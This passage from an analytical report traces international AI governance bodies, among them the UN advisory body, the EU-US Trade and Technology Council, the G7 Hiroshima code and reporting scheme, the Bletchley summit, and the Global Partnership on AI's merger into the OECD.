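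The full group met 19 times over five years, according to ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*. The last meeting, in Geneva from 3 to 5 July 2023, had 179 participants, 103 of them online. One aim was to finish the documents that ITU's meeting report called "sufficiently mature", which suggests that others were not ready.

On the meeting's final day, ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization launched a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health. The focus group closed on 30 September, and the successor held its first meeting in Riyadh a month later, with nearly 400 participants from 42 countries. According to ITU, the participants decided to bring back only some of the old working and topic groups. In a concept note, ITU planned to fit the existing community of experts into the new structure and to add groups on subjects such as intellectual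 property. The initiative later met in Singapore, and ITU's 2025 report *AI Standards for Global Impact* has a section on it.

The focus group's closure was planned, and the evidence for this is unusually good because there is a closing date, a named successor and a record of the successor's meetings. WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* explains that the focus group had recognised the need for a long-term structure.

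The purpose seems to have changed in the handover. The founders had asked the focus group to evaluate medical AI, whereas WHO says the successor's mission is to "enable, facilitate, and implement AI in healthcare". Testing may still be part of that, since ITU said the initiative would develop technical standards and support evidence-based decisions. But an organisation meant to spread the use of AI in healthcare has less reason to publish poor test results.

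### Why the UN's advisory body took three years to form

On 11 June 2020 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, issued a plan for international cooperation on digital technology. It followed a 2019 report by a panel he had set up in 2018, according to the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. In the plan he said he intended to create an advisory body on AI. The body would, among other things, help countries build the capacity to develop and use AI and make up for the lack of representation in global discussions, according to the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*. Governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups would take part and could use the body to compare views on standards, according to CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*.

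Guterres named the members in October 2023, 40 months later. The reasons for the delay have to be inferred mostly from the order of events, and the first is that he had promised little. eTrade for all's *Digital Roadmap* ranked his commitments by strength. He "will establish" a coalition on digital inclusion, but he only "intend[s] to establish" the AI body. He also only intended to appoint a Technology Envoy, but he set a date of 2021 for that appointment and none for the AI body. The promise was also his own. No assembly of governments had asked for the body by a deadline, whereas the Council of Europe's ministers had set one for their committee.

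The envoy's office was to house the advisory body, but the first envoy went on leave within days of taking up the post in January 2021. Guterres did not name a permanent successor, Amandeep Singh Gill, until June 2022. The vacancy can account for less than half of the delay, though, because another 16 months passed before the body existed.

Governments also had little reason to press for another body on AI, which would have competed for the same officials' time. The Global Partnership launched four days after Guterres published his plan, and UNESCO's experts were already drafting their recommendation. Wealthy democracies had the OECD and the Partnership, and countries outside those groups had a say at UNESCO.

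Interest revived after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Guterres told the Security Council in July 2023 that he was convening the advisory body, and named its 39 members three months later. They served as individuals, so governments did not have the seats that the 2020 plan had suggested.

The body finished its work in much less time than it took to form. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, with seven recommendations for strengthening international governance, according to *International Organisations and AI*, a guide from the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR. One was for a scientific panel, which the General Assembly later created. The advisory body had then done what Guterres asked, so "closed" is the right term. The delay in forming it probably reduced its chance to shape the field, because in 2020 it would have been one of the first international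 groups to advise on AI, and by 2023 it had many rivals.

### The Trade and Technology Council's shared vocabulary

The EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021. Its co-chairs, senior American ministers and European commissioners, met roughly twice a year, starting in Pittsburgh that September. Officials worked in groups between meetings, and one subgroup dealt with AI terms.

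In May 2022 the EU and the US announced that they would write a joint plan for evaluating AI and managing its risks. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council published it that December as the *Joint TTC Roadmap* (2022), which covered shared terms, cooperation on technical standards and the monitoring of AI risks. According to the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, the aim was to make the two sides' policies work together, without making their rules the same, by agreeing on what words such as "risk", "harm", "bias" and "robustness" mean. Officials would compare how these words were used in the EU's AI Act and in American documents such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary AI risk management framework for organisations that use AI.

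In NIST's framework, the consequences that make up a risk can be positive or negative, while the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company that used one risk assessment for both the US and the EU could therefore follow NIST's framework and still have to redo parts of the assessment to comply with the AI Act.

The officials published a first list of terms with the fourth ministerial meeting on 31 May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement*. The European Commission (2023) invited public comments until 24 November. The officials prepared a second edition for the sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024, adding 13 terms and amending 24, according to the EU-US Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition*. The number of amendments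 suggests that the experts took the consultation seriously.

*The consumer perspective on the joint EU US roadmap on AI* (2023) objected that EU product safety and chemicals laws already define "safety" and "risk", and that only the EU's Court of Justice can say what those definitions mean. Officials in a transatlantic working group could not change them. The objection is correct about EU law, but engineers who write technical standards and companies that follow voluntary guidance can still use a shared glossary that no court enforces. Timing did more to limit the glossary's influence on legislation. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, weeks before the glossary's second edition came out, and EU lawmakers had already taken their definition of an AI system from the OECD.

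*Adaptation or Atrophy*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found that the council had mostly failed to produce groundbreaking results and was more valuable as a channel between the co-chairs and their officials. That benefit is fragile because it depends on the same people continuing to meet.

The sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, was the last. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, had called it the "capstone". Both sides had elections in 2024, and the European Commission said only that they would consider the lessons learned and "possible ways forward", Eunews (2024) reported. The council was already losing momentum before Donald Trump won the US election in November. In March 2025 PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, noted that at least one further meeting should have taken place in late 2024 or early 2025. The Biden administration was in office for most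 of that period.

PISM also outlined a scenario in which the new administration would not bother to abolish a body with such a low profile, but would ignore its meetings, and the council would cease to operate in practice. PISM thought it moderately likely that the council would instead continue in a reduced form. The first outcome looks correct so far. At two meetings a year, ministers had missed about five by December 2026, and neither side had published a closure notice.

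Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, negotiated on trade directly, so they had little need of a council of ministers and commissioners. They agreed a tariff deal in July 2025, and EU governments gave it final approval in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026).

Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, describes the two sides as gradually moving closer on AI governance even as political hostility got in the way of technical cooperation. He treats the White House's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point for European officials. The attempt came nearly two years after ministers last met, so it cannot have caused the council's lapse, but it makes a revival less likely. If Scott is right about AI policy, the council stopped while its members still had things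 to agree on. It depended on political leaders wanting to meet, and it had no treaty or permanent staff to keep the work going without them.

### The AI Partnership for Defense after two reorganisations

In September 2020 about 100 officials from 13 democratic countries met online for two days to discuss how their armed forces could use AI ethically. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office that then coordinated military AI projects, hosted the meeting and called the new forum the AI Partnership for Defense. It hoped members would move from principles to technical cooperation on data and algorithms, according to Breaking Defense's *13 nations meet on ethics for military AI* (2020).

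The partnership grew to 16 members in May 2021. Other countries also hosted its meetings. Britain was the first, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum*, and Canada followed in March 2022. JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022) reported that earlier meetings had covered ethics, data preparation and staff training.

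By then the Pentagon was reorganising the host office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the deputy defence secretary ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in December 2021 as the center's successor. The new office reported directly to the deputy secretary, a higher position than the center had held.

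The partnership survived that change. CDAO held the seventh meeting with Norway's defence ministry in June 2023, on data quality, and CDAO (2024) reported on a ninth, about buying AI and working with partners. But meetings became less frequent, with five in the first 18 months and six in the next 39.

The tenth meeting, in Virginia in October 2024, was the first in person. According to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024), members used panels and tabletop exercises to discuss how to put the responsible use of AI into practice, and CDAO valued the "confidential setting" because it encouraged candour. Confidentiality is sensible for armed forces, but it makes the partnership's work hard for outsiders to judge. The announced subjects suggest that members mainly exchanged advice. If they also shared data or built software together, as the founders had hoped, they did not publicise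 it.

The eleventh meeting took place on 25 June 2025, with presentations on military uses of AI, including autonomous missions and working prototypes. CDAO announced it on 13 August (CDAO, 2025). The next day Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, moved CDAO under the official in charge of research and engineering, so its head no longer reported to him directly. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the first director of the old center, said the move signalled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. Supporters argued that it would speed up the path from laboratory to battlefield.

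No later meeting has come to light. The eleven known meetings were about six months apart on average, and by December 2026 more than 17 months had passed since the last. In December 2025 the newest post on CDAO's blog was still the one about the eleventh meeting, but there had been no new posts on any subject for four months, so this is weak evidence about any one programme. CDAO's account of its history, which has entries up to 2026, omits the partnership.

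Despite the timing, changed priorities are at least as likely an explanation as the demotion, because the reorganisation of 2021 and 2022 had not stopped the meetings. CDAO's stated aims in 2026 put speed and lethality first, and their only reference to allies is in a line about confidence. The Pentagon's work on responsible AI, the subject of the tenth meeting, was also short-staffed. In February 2026 the office in charge of it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

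In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" in official documents and websites. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported the department's statement that "defense partnerships" would continue uninterrupted. That could include the 16-nation forum, but it could just as well mean agreements with companies. The office's redesigned website is little help, because it names only two officials and omits basic details about priorities and structure (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

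The partnership is therefore probably dormant rather than closed. The Pentagon has not announced an end to it, and a confidential forum could have met without publicity. But CDAO publicised earlier meetings, and Britain and Canada had both been willing to host. Any member could in principle revive the partnership, but the Pentagon created and led it, so an ally would find it awkward to call the next meeting without American support.

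### GlobalPolicy.AI and the problem of too many bodies

By 2021 there were so many international AI programmes that officials had trouble keeping track of them. The OECD acknowledged the difficulty when it created a single website, GlobalPolicy.AI, with the Council of Europe, the European Commission, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), the Inter-American Development Bank, the UN, UNESCO and the World Bank. The partners launched the site on 14 September 2021 as a "one-stop shop" for data, research and good practice in AI policy, according to FRA's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Canada and France had once wanted their panel to play a similar role, but the Global Partnership was not among the eight partners.

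The site required much less of its members than the other initiatives did. They did not have to agree on a text, and each could keep its own programmes while the site directed visitors to them. This made the site easy to launch, but nobody had a strong reason to maintain it. The OECD already had its AI Policy Observatory, with its own staff and database, where officials could compare national policies without using the site. The OECD's timeline of its AI work lists other launches from 2021 but not this one.

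The partners promoted the site in a webinar and then in a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2021, described in the forum's *IGF 2021 Open Forum #16 Globalpolicy.ai* (2021). That session is the last dated activity found for the site, but it took place only three months after the launch. The site could have stayed useful for years without events, and the partners could have kept cooperating on it. Its fate is uncertain, and the evidence for a lapse is much thinner than for the Trade and Technology Council, which met on a regular schedule, making a gap easier to notice.

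## 2022 to 2023: Governments take advanced AI to new forums

The Global Partnership's ministers had just chosen their themes for the coming year when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the release disrupted the experts' plans. American officials soon asked the experts for a quick analysis of how generative AI would worsen the problems governments already had. Inma Martinez, a technology adviser nominated by Spain, had just become the experts' chair. In January 2023 she called the group leaders together and proposed a town hall meeting with the member governments, which took place on 15 May.

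In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), Martinez wrote that the experts could react because she had a direct relationship with one of the member governments. She asked for a protocol to make such exchanges easier. After three years, the partnership apparently still had no routine way for governments to ask its experts urgent questions.

At the town hall, officials asked which risks existing rules had missed, whether large language models needed requirements of their own, and who would be liable when a system caused harm. These were mostly questions about law, which the partnership's terms of reference left to others. Officials also asked how to measure the models' performance. For the newest models, the companies that built them had most of the answers. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) observed that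 only a few countries and laboratories were building such systems and that most of the world had no insight into the work. In October, Alan Paic, the head of the partnership's secretariat, said that a few large companies did much of the research and that the public sector was far behind, according to captions published by the IGF (2023), the UN's internet forum.

Before ChatGPT, the partnership's members mainly wanted help applying principles they had already agreed on. After its release, they needed to know what the latest models could do, and they wanted answers within months.

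### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima four days after the town hall. They told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, called the Hiroshima AI Process, and to hold its discussions by the end of the year. They encouraged the OECD to consider analysing the effects of new policies, and the Global Partnership "to conduct practical projects". Martinez described the request more grandly, as a call for advice and strategic solutions.

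In July and August, OECD staff drafted a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, using information from the G7 governments. On 7 September the G7 ministers used it to begin work on guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. They called the code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". The G7 leaders welcomed both texts on 30 October, and the ministers endorsed the full package on 1 December. The code took only a little over five months, partly because few governments had to agree and partly because they built on the OECD Principles.

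The code lists eleven actions. A company building a new language model should look for risks during development and reduce them before release. It should publish what the model can and cannot do, watch for misuse after release, and share information about incidents with governments and other companies. It should also guard against theft and insider threats, and develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated material. Other actions concern safety research, uses that benefit society, and technical standards. The ministers' September draft had ten actions, and the final version added one on protecting personal data and intellectual property.

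Most of these actions leave the company to judge how much is enough. For example, the company should take "appropriate measures" against risk, but the governments did not specify which tests it should run or what result should stop a release. They also left each country free to use laws, voluntary commitments or both. This made it easier for the EU, which was close to passing its AI Act, to agree with the United States, which had no general AI law.

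The ministers gave the Global Partnership a part in projects with the OECD and UNESCO, including the competition on trust in generative AI and work by the planned support centre in Tokyo. Martinez reported that the experts had 18 solutions in progress for the G7's ten areas of concern, though some came from projects that had begun before the G7 asked. She also wrote that governments had included some of the experts' ideas in "Executive Orders and AI directives", but she did not name any.

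### What companies report

In December 2023 the ministers promised to propose ways of monitoring companies' progress in following the voluntary code, in consultation with the OECD. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to develop them, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries and opened it to all eligible organisations on 7 February 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to promise a report, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

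Companies answer questions under seven headings, including risk evaluation, information security, incident management and the labelling of AI content. Together, the headings cover the code's eleven actions. Each company must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and report again at least every 12 months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD publishes the reports on its AI Policy Observatory.

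Customers, journalists and regulators could all use the reports, but the clearest evidence of use is a study by the OECD's own staff of how developers manage risk, based on the first 25 reports. Readers must largely take the companies' word for what they do. CADE reported that the OECD does not regard listing a company as an endorsement or certification. A company that tested its models carelessly could still truthfully report that it tests them, though its written answers might give a careful reader reason for doubt.

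Companies and other organisations filed 25 reports in 2025. By 4 May 2026 the number of organisations that had published a report was still 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the American policy group CAIDP. Later that month the OECD released a revised questionnaire, which opened the scheme to companies that use advanced AI as well as those that build it, simplified reporting for small firms, and took account of AI agents. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many companies report a practice and see what each one means by it.

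The OECD received 31 reports under the new version between June and September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, posted that November. The two rounds produced 56 reports in total, but some organisations probably filed in both, so between 31 and 56 organisations have ever reported. More than 50 companies had pledged to take part when the new version came out, according to the OECD (2026), so at most about three in five had reported by the end of September. The OECD has extended the reporting deadline for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027, probably in the hope of receiving more reports.

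The increase is not evidence that more developers of the most advanced models are reporting, because the revision also opened reporting to many other kinds of company. A better measure would be how many leading developers report every year and whether their answers become more specific.

The revision also reduced the work of reporting for companies that sell in Europe. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the questions with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. It found that 80% of the questions concerned subjects that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, matched the rules strongly or partly. A company that has already gathered evidence for the EU can reuse much of it in its Hiroshima report, which makes some of that evidence public.

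### The summit at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. In its announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the government promised to build on recent discussions at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership. Chatham House recalled that some critics objected at the time to adding another process to an already crowded field.

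British officials answered that the summit would have a different subject. It would focus on the misuse of the most capable models, such as for help with a biological or cyber attack, and on the loss of human control over advanced systems. Officials considered existing international processes the best place to deal with misinformation, bias and job losses, and wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

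Britain chose that division of labour. The Global Partnership's mandate did not exclude the safety of advanced models, and its experts had warned about them before ChatGPT appeared. Its responsible AI group included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the best-known academics to warn about losing control of AI.

About 150 people attended the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The guests included Chinese officials, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, and most of the leading American and European developers. The UK government invited the Global Partnership as one of seven multilateral organisations, along with the OECD and the UN. On the first day 28 countries, by the British count, agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

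Sunak had faced criticism for inviting China. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he replied that a serious strategy had to start by "engaging all the world's leading AI powers". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the declaration a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" that added nothing to the UNESCO and OECD texts. Much of the wording deserves that criticism, but the signatures mattered more than it implies. China had not signed the OECD's Recommendation, and the G20 principles it accepted in 2019 predated the current models.

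Governments at the summit also backed a report on the state of the science, and Sunak said the UN's climate panel had inspired the idea. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing. Canada and France had proposed an AI version of the climate panel in 2018, and Bengio had co-chaired the Global Partnership's responsible AI group when it began. Britain was thus reviving the partnership's original purpose outside the partnership, with one of its former leaders in charge.

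On the second day of the summit, leaders from ten countries and the EU agreed with ten companies to work together on testing new models before and after release. The tests would cover risks to national security, public safety and society. Governments planned to share the results with other countries where they could do so safely, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same day. The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had spent four months building, and its first job was to prepare tests for the models expected in 2024. The United States announced its own institute during the summit.

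### Whether governments sidelined the Global Partnership

The partnership had a place in both processes, but governments gave the main jobs to others.

| Job in 2023 | Who did it | The Global Partnership's part |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the risks of generative AI for the G7 | OECD staff | None named |
| Principles and code of conduct | G7 governments | Partner at ministers' meetings |
| Projects on disinformation and trust | OECD, UNESCO, Global Partnership and others | Joint organiser, with a new centre in Tokyo |
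| Monitoring of the code | OECD, from 2024 | None named |
| Report on the state of the science | Bengio's writing group, for Britain | One of several bodies whose work the report might complement |
| Tests of new models | National governments with companies | None, though Sunak said the agreement built on its work |

The limits on the partnership's mandate explain most of what happened in the G7. In 2022 its members had told it to apply principles "rather than" develop norms, so writing a code of conduct fell outside its mandate. The leaders' request for practical projects fitted that limit. Martinez also accepted the limit, describing the experts' aim as "real solutions for real problems beyond policy". Hostility towards the partnership is an unlikely explanation, because Japan held the G7 presidency and the partnership's lead chair at the same time. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who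 worked on both, told the internet forum that he hoped cooperation with the Hiroshima process would make the partnership better known.

The partnership's mandate explains less about the Bletchley summit. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is applied work, and the partnership's experts had proposed something similar. Their plan for 2024 included a project to audit whether AI developers followed safety codes. But the project needed a member government to adopt and fund it, because the basic project funding from Canada and France did not cover it.

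Access to models was a more serious obstacle at Bletchley. Sunak thanked the companies for agreeing to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. The partnership's experts were unpaid volunteers who published their results, and any one member government could block a significant offer of help from a company. A developer would have had good reason to prefer a national institute with its own staff and secure computers, especially for tests related to weapons. The British taskforce also had £100 million, more than forty times what the partnership's Montreal centre had put into its projects by March 2024. More money might have solved the staffing problem, but companies would still have been uncomfortable sharing secrets with a group of 29 members.

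China's absence from the Global Partnership helps to explain the summit's guest list and declaration, but not the decision to hold it. In June, Downing Street was still describing an event for "like-minded countries", according to City AM's *Sunak in DC*. China's absence also doesn't explain the testing agreement, because China did not take part in it. All eleven governments and institutions that did were founding members of the partnership, so they could have used it without admitting anyone new.

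British ambition probably had more influence on the choice of a summit. The June announcement promoted Britain's AI industry and its freedom to act quickly outside the EU. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that Sunak wanted Britain at the forefront of the response to AI's risks, and that Washington was unwilling to give up much of the lead. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" the British bid. A special meeting of the partnership could not have served Britain's ambition as well, because Japan held the chair and India was about to take over. A summit also let Britain choose the subject, the guests and the date.

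The partnership was therefore sidelined, but its members probably never decided in 2023 to sideline it. They had limited its job and budget earlier, and did not lift those limits when their needs changed. They also could not agree on a new host for its staff, which gave them another reason to place urgent work elsewhere.

At the internet forum in October, an official from India, the partnership's next chair, said her government wanted the partnership to become for AI what the World Health Organization is for health. Three weeks later, in its chair's summary of the summit, the UK government commended the partnership for "applied research and practical activities" and welcomed India's plan to host the partnership's December meeting. For the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit participants list* (2024) included only the European Commission, the OECD and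 the UN under multilateral organisations. The Global Partnership was missing, but so were UNESCO and the Council of Europe, so the organisers may have wanted a shorter list.

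## 2023 to 2026: The Global Partnership merges into the OECD

In 2023, as governments set up new forums for advanced AI, the Global Partnership's members were trying to agree on who would employ its staff. The memorandum under which the OECD hosted the secretariat ended that December, and talks on a new one failed. GPAI's June 2024 concept note for the merger gives no reason for the failure, but the priorities that members set a few months later offer a hint. They wanted a body that kept its name, represented more countries, worked closely with experts and served its members. The wish for a body that served its members suggests that some governments felt they were paying for a partnership that others ran, which fits the complaint about the two founders that Brookings reported.

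Ministers extended the hosting arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024. At their December 2023 summit in New Delhi, they also promised to strengthen the partnership's "unique and independent identity" and welcomed the chair's proposal for a small working group to decide what form the partnership should take. Eighteen of the 29 members joined the group at first, and it met five times between January and May 2024.

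On 7 March the working group offered the Executive Council two options. The partnership could keep its existing structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a new joint body with the OECD under the old name. The council chose the joint body the same day.

The first option would have preserved the voting rules and the experts' control over their reports. But members would have had less than four months to find another employer for the staff and agree on how to pay it, after failing for a year to renew terms with their existing host. The joint body would use the OECD's financial rules and needed no new funding agreement, so the deadline favoured the merger, whatever members thought of it in principle.

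The last arguments were about the expert support centres and the countries outside the OECD, which had the most to lose. In early June the Executive Council approved the plan on condition that more be added about the centres. One member then asked for clearer wording on budget oversight and on the equal standing of non-OECD countries. The Executive Council approved the final version on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to object, with silence counting as approval. The old arrangement expired on 30 June, and CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, dates the integrated partnership from 1 July.

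Ministers met in New Delhi on 3 July 2024, some of them online, according to the Indian Press Information Bureau's *GPAI members come to a consensus about the future vision of GPAI* (2024). In the declaration from that meeting, GPAI (2024) recalled the promise of an independent identity and announced the partnership with the OECD.

### What the new rules changed

| Subject | Terms of 2022 | Integrated partnership |
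|---|---|---|
| Members | 29, admitted one by one | All OECD and Global Partnership members, 44 countries and the EU at the start |
| Decisions | Two-thirds vote if a member objected | Consensus |
| Annual payment | EUR 54,000 from each member by 2024 | EUR 20,000 from members that do not pay into the OECD's core budget |
| Secretariat | Hosted by the OECD under a temporary memorandum | Part of the OECD |
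| Experts | 100 to 150, with three-year terms and an elected chair | One community merged with the OECD's network, without fixed terms |
| Approval of reports | The experts who led the project | The Plenary, where every member government sits |
| Support centres | Ran the working groups' projects | Observers in the Plenary, with a seat each on the Steering Group |

The Plenary is the main working body and meets at least twice a year. It approves the budget and work programme, admits members and clears reports for publication. Ministers meet as the Council to give general direction. Between meetings, a Steering Group of interested governments, experts and other outside groups prepares proposals but cannot make decisions.

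The change to publishing matters most for the experts. Suppose a group of them wanted to recommend that employers test recruitment software for bias. Under the 2022 terms, the project's leaders made the final decision on the text. Now the OECD's staff would prepare an outline with the experts and take it to the Steering Group and the Plenary. The staff would then write the full report and bring it back to the Plenary, which could publish it under the partnership's name only if no government objected. Blocking a proposal used to take ten of the 29 members, but when the joint body launched, any one of its 45 members could do it.

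The experts can also publish work outside the official programme under a separate "affiliated" brand, with a logo that resembles the partnership's. They must first tell the members, who then have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the use of the brand. The concept note does not give members a veto over these projects or specify what happens if a member objects strongly. Affiliated projects get no money from the partnership's budget, so the experts can pursue them only if someone else pays.

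In return, the experts can now work on policy, which the old terms had largely ruled out, although governments decide what is published. The new Plenary handles analysis, guidance and policy frameworks. The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), a speech given at the Belgrade summit that December, lists developing policy standards among the joint body's possible contributions.

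Countries outside the OECD also had reason to worry, because the merger put their partnership inside an organisation they did not belong to. Under the concept note, they would have the same rights as OECD members in every discussion and decision, and the OECD was making their citizens eligible for jobs in the secretariat. Their fee fell by almost two-thirds, and a country already paying to take part in the OECD's working party on AI would owe only the new fee.

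The promised equality does not fully extend to money. The partnership approves its own budget, but according to the concept note, this is part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD members adopt. The eight member countries now outside the OECD together owe EUR 160,000 a year, about a tenth of what the old secretariat could have collected from all its members. The rest of the secretariat's funding comes mainly from the OECD's core budget. This is much safer than the voluntary payments the partnership had relied on, but it makes the work depend on how highly OECD governments rank AI among the organisation's other activities.

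So far, the choice of chairs has followed the rule on equal standing. India and Slovakia shared the post for the rest of 2024, Serbia and Slovakia in 2025, and South Korea and Singapore in 2026, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site. Each pair included one OECD member and one non-member.

### From Belgrade to New Delhi

The new Plenary first met on 12 and 13 November 2024, and ministers met in Belgrade on 4 December. CEIMIA reported that the summit there drew more than 1,200 people, including over 100 of the partnership's experts. In the Belgrade declaration, five months after the merger, GPAI (2024) confirmed that its official name was still the Global Partnership on AI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

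The members also promised work on jobs, data, intellectual property, the environment, farming and biotechnology, among other subjects. The list is broad enough to cover almost anything the OECD or the old partnership had been doing.

According to the official record of the Belgrade meeting, someone suggested mentioning UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics, and the chair replied that members were "not fully aligned" on it (GPAI, 2025). The final declaration leaves it out, although the partnership's ministers had reaffirmed the same Recommendation in New Delhi in July. The objection may have come from one of the 16 countries that joined through the merger, or an old member may have changed its mind. Either way, the new rule let a minority keep out a reference that the old partnership had accepted. The omission did little harm, but a report that criticised a member's laws would face the same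 rule.

Ministers left Belgrade with an agreed text that they had not formally adopted, because one delegation needed more time for its internal approvals. That delegation may have been the EU's, since the Council of the European Union finished voting on the declaration on 19 December, with every EU government in favour. The Government of Serbia later announced in *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that all 44 countries and the EU had consented.

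Attendance is a rough measure of governments' interest. The record lists delegations from 36 of the 44 countries: 26 of the 28 that had belonged to the partnership before the merger, and ten of the 16 newcomers. All six countries from outside the OECD took part, Senegal and Singapore online. The newcomers had not applied for membership, so their lower turnout is unsurprising.

The partnership's next ministerial Council was due in Bratislava in late 2025. That May, Slovakia told other EU governments that ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" there, welcoming the partnership's recent work and setting its direction for 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit (Bratislava, 25-26 November 2025)* (2025). Ministers seem not to have adopted it. In June 2026 the OECD's list of the partnership's declarations still ended with Belgrade. Cedefop,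 the EU's agency for vocational training, described the events in Bratislava that week as an AI summit, a ministerial meeting on education and an OECD forum on skills, and did not mention a Council of the partnership.

The reason is unclear. The United States had changed administrations in January 2025, and the consensus rule lets a single government block a declaration, but no published record shows that any government did. The host pays for Council meetings, so Slovakia may equally have decided that an AI summit with a wider audience was a better use of its money.

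Ministers and senior officials did meet in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI summit, but the meeting produced a summary from the two co-chairs instead of a declaration. In it, the co-chairs praised the integrated partnership as a success and named the Belgrade declaration as its guide (GPAI, 2026), which makes it still less likely that ministers adopted a text in Bratislava. A chairs' summary is easier to produce than a declaration because other governments do not have to approve each sentence, but it also commits them to less. Under the concept note, ministers were expected to meet about once a year and adopt a statement each time, though members could change how often they met. No later Council meeting is known.

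### Who has joined

The partnership grew from 29 members before the merger to 46 countries and the EU in 2026. Most of that growth came from the merger, which added every OECD country that had not already joined. Two countries have since applied and been admitted. Malta announced its admission on 13 February 2026, according to *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) from Malta's Ministry for the Economy, and Saudi Arabia announced its admission at the New Delhi summit the following week.

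Admitting two countries in about 20 months, neither of them poor, is a slow start for a body that wanted to attract developing countries. The fee is probably not the main obstacle, since it is less than half its old level. According to *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, applicants must also accept the OECD's Recommendation, be able to nominate experts, and show an active role in promoting responsible AI "grounded in human rights". Every existing member must then agree.

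Saudi Arabia's admission raises the question of how strictly members apply the human rights condition. The founders had presented the partnership as a group of democracies, and in Belgrade its ministers reaffirmed their belief in democracy and individual liberty. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. Its officials pointed to other qualifications. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) reported that the head of the country's AI authority said it had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI observatory, the third-highest number in the world. That number is evidence of an active government, but it only counts submitted policies, which can restrict rights as well as protect them.

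There is a good case for admitting Saudi Arabia, a wealthy country that is spending heavily on AI, because a partnership that excluded such governments would know less about how they use the technology. But in admitting it, the members gave up some of the shared political identity that had made it easier for them to work together, while keeping a rule that requires all of them to agree.

### The partnership's current work

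In New Delhi, members discussed six lines of work for the partnership. They wanted to expand tracking of national AI policies and add live data on computing capacity and investment. They planned to make the Hiroshima reporting scheme for AI companies easier to use, and to keep studying AI agents. They also wanted more open-source tools in a public catalogue, a toolkit to help governments outside the partnership write AI policy, and research on AI in farming and other important sectors.

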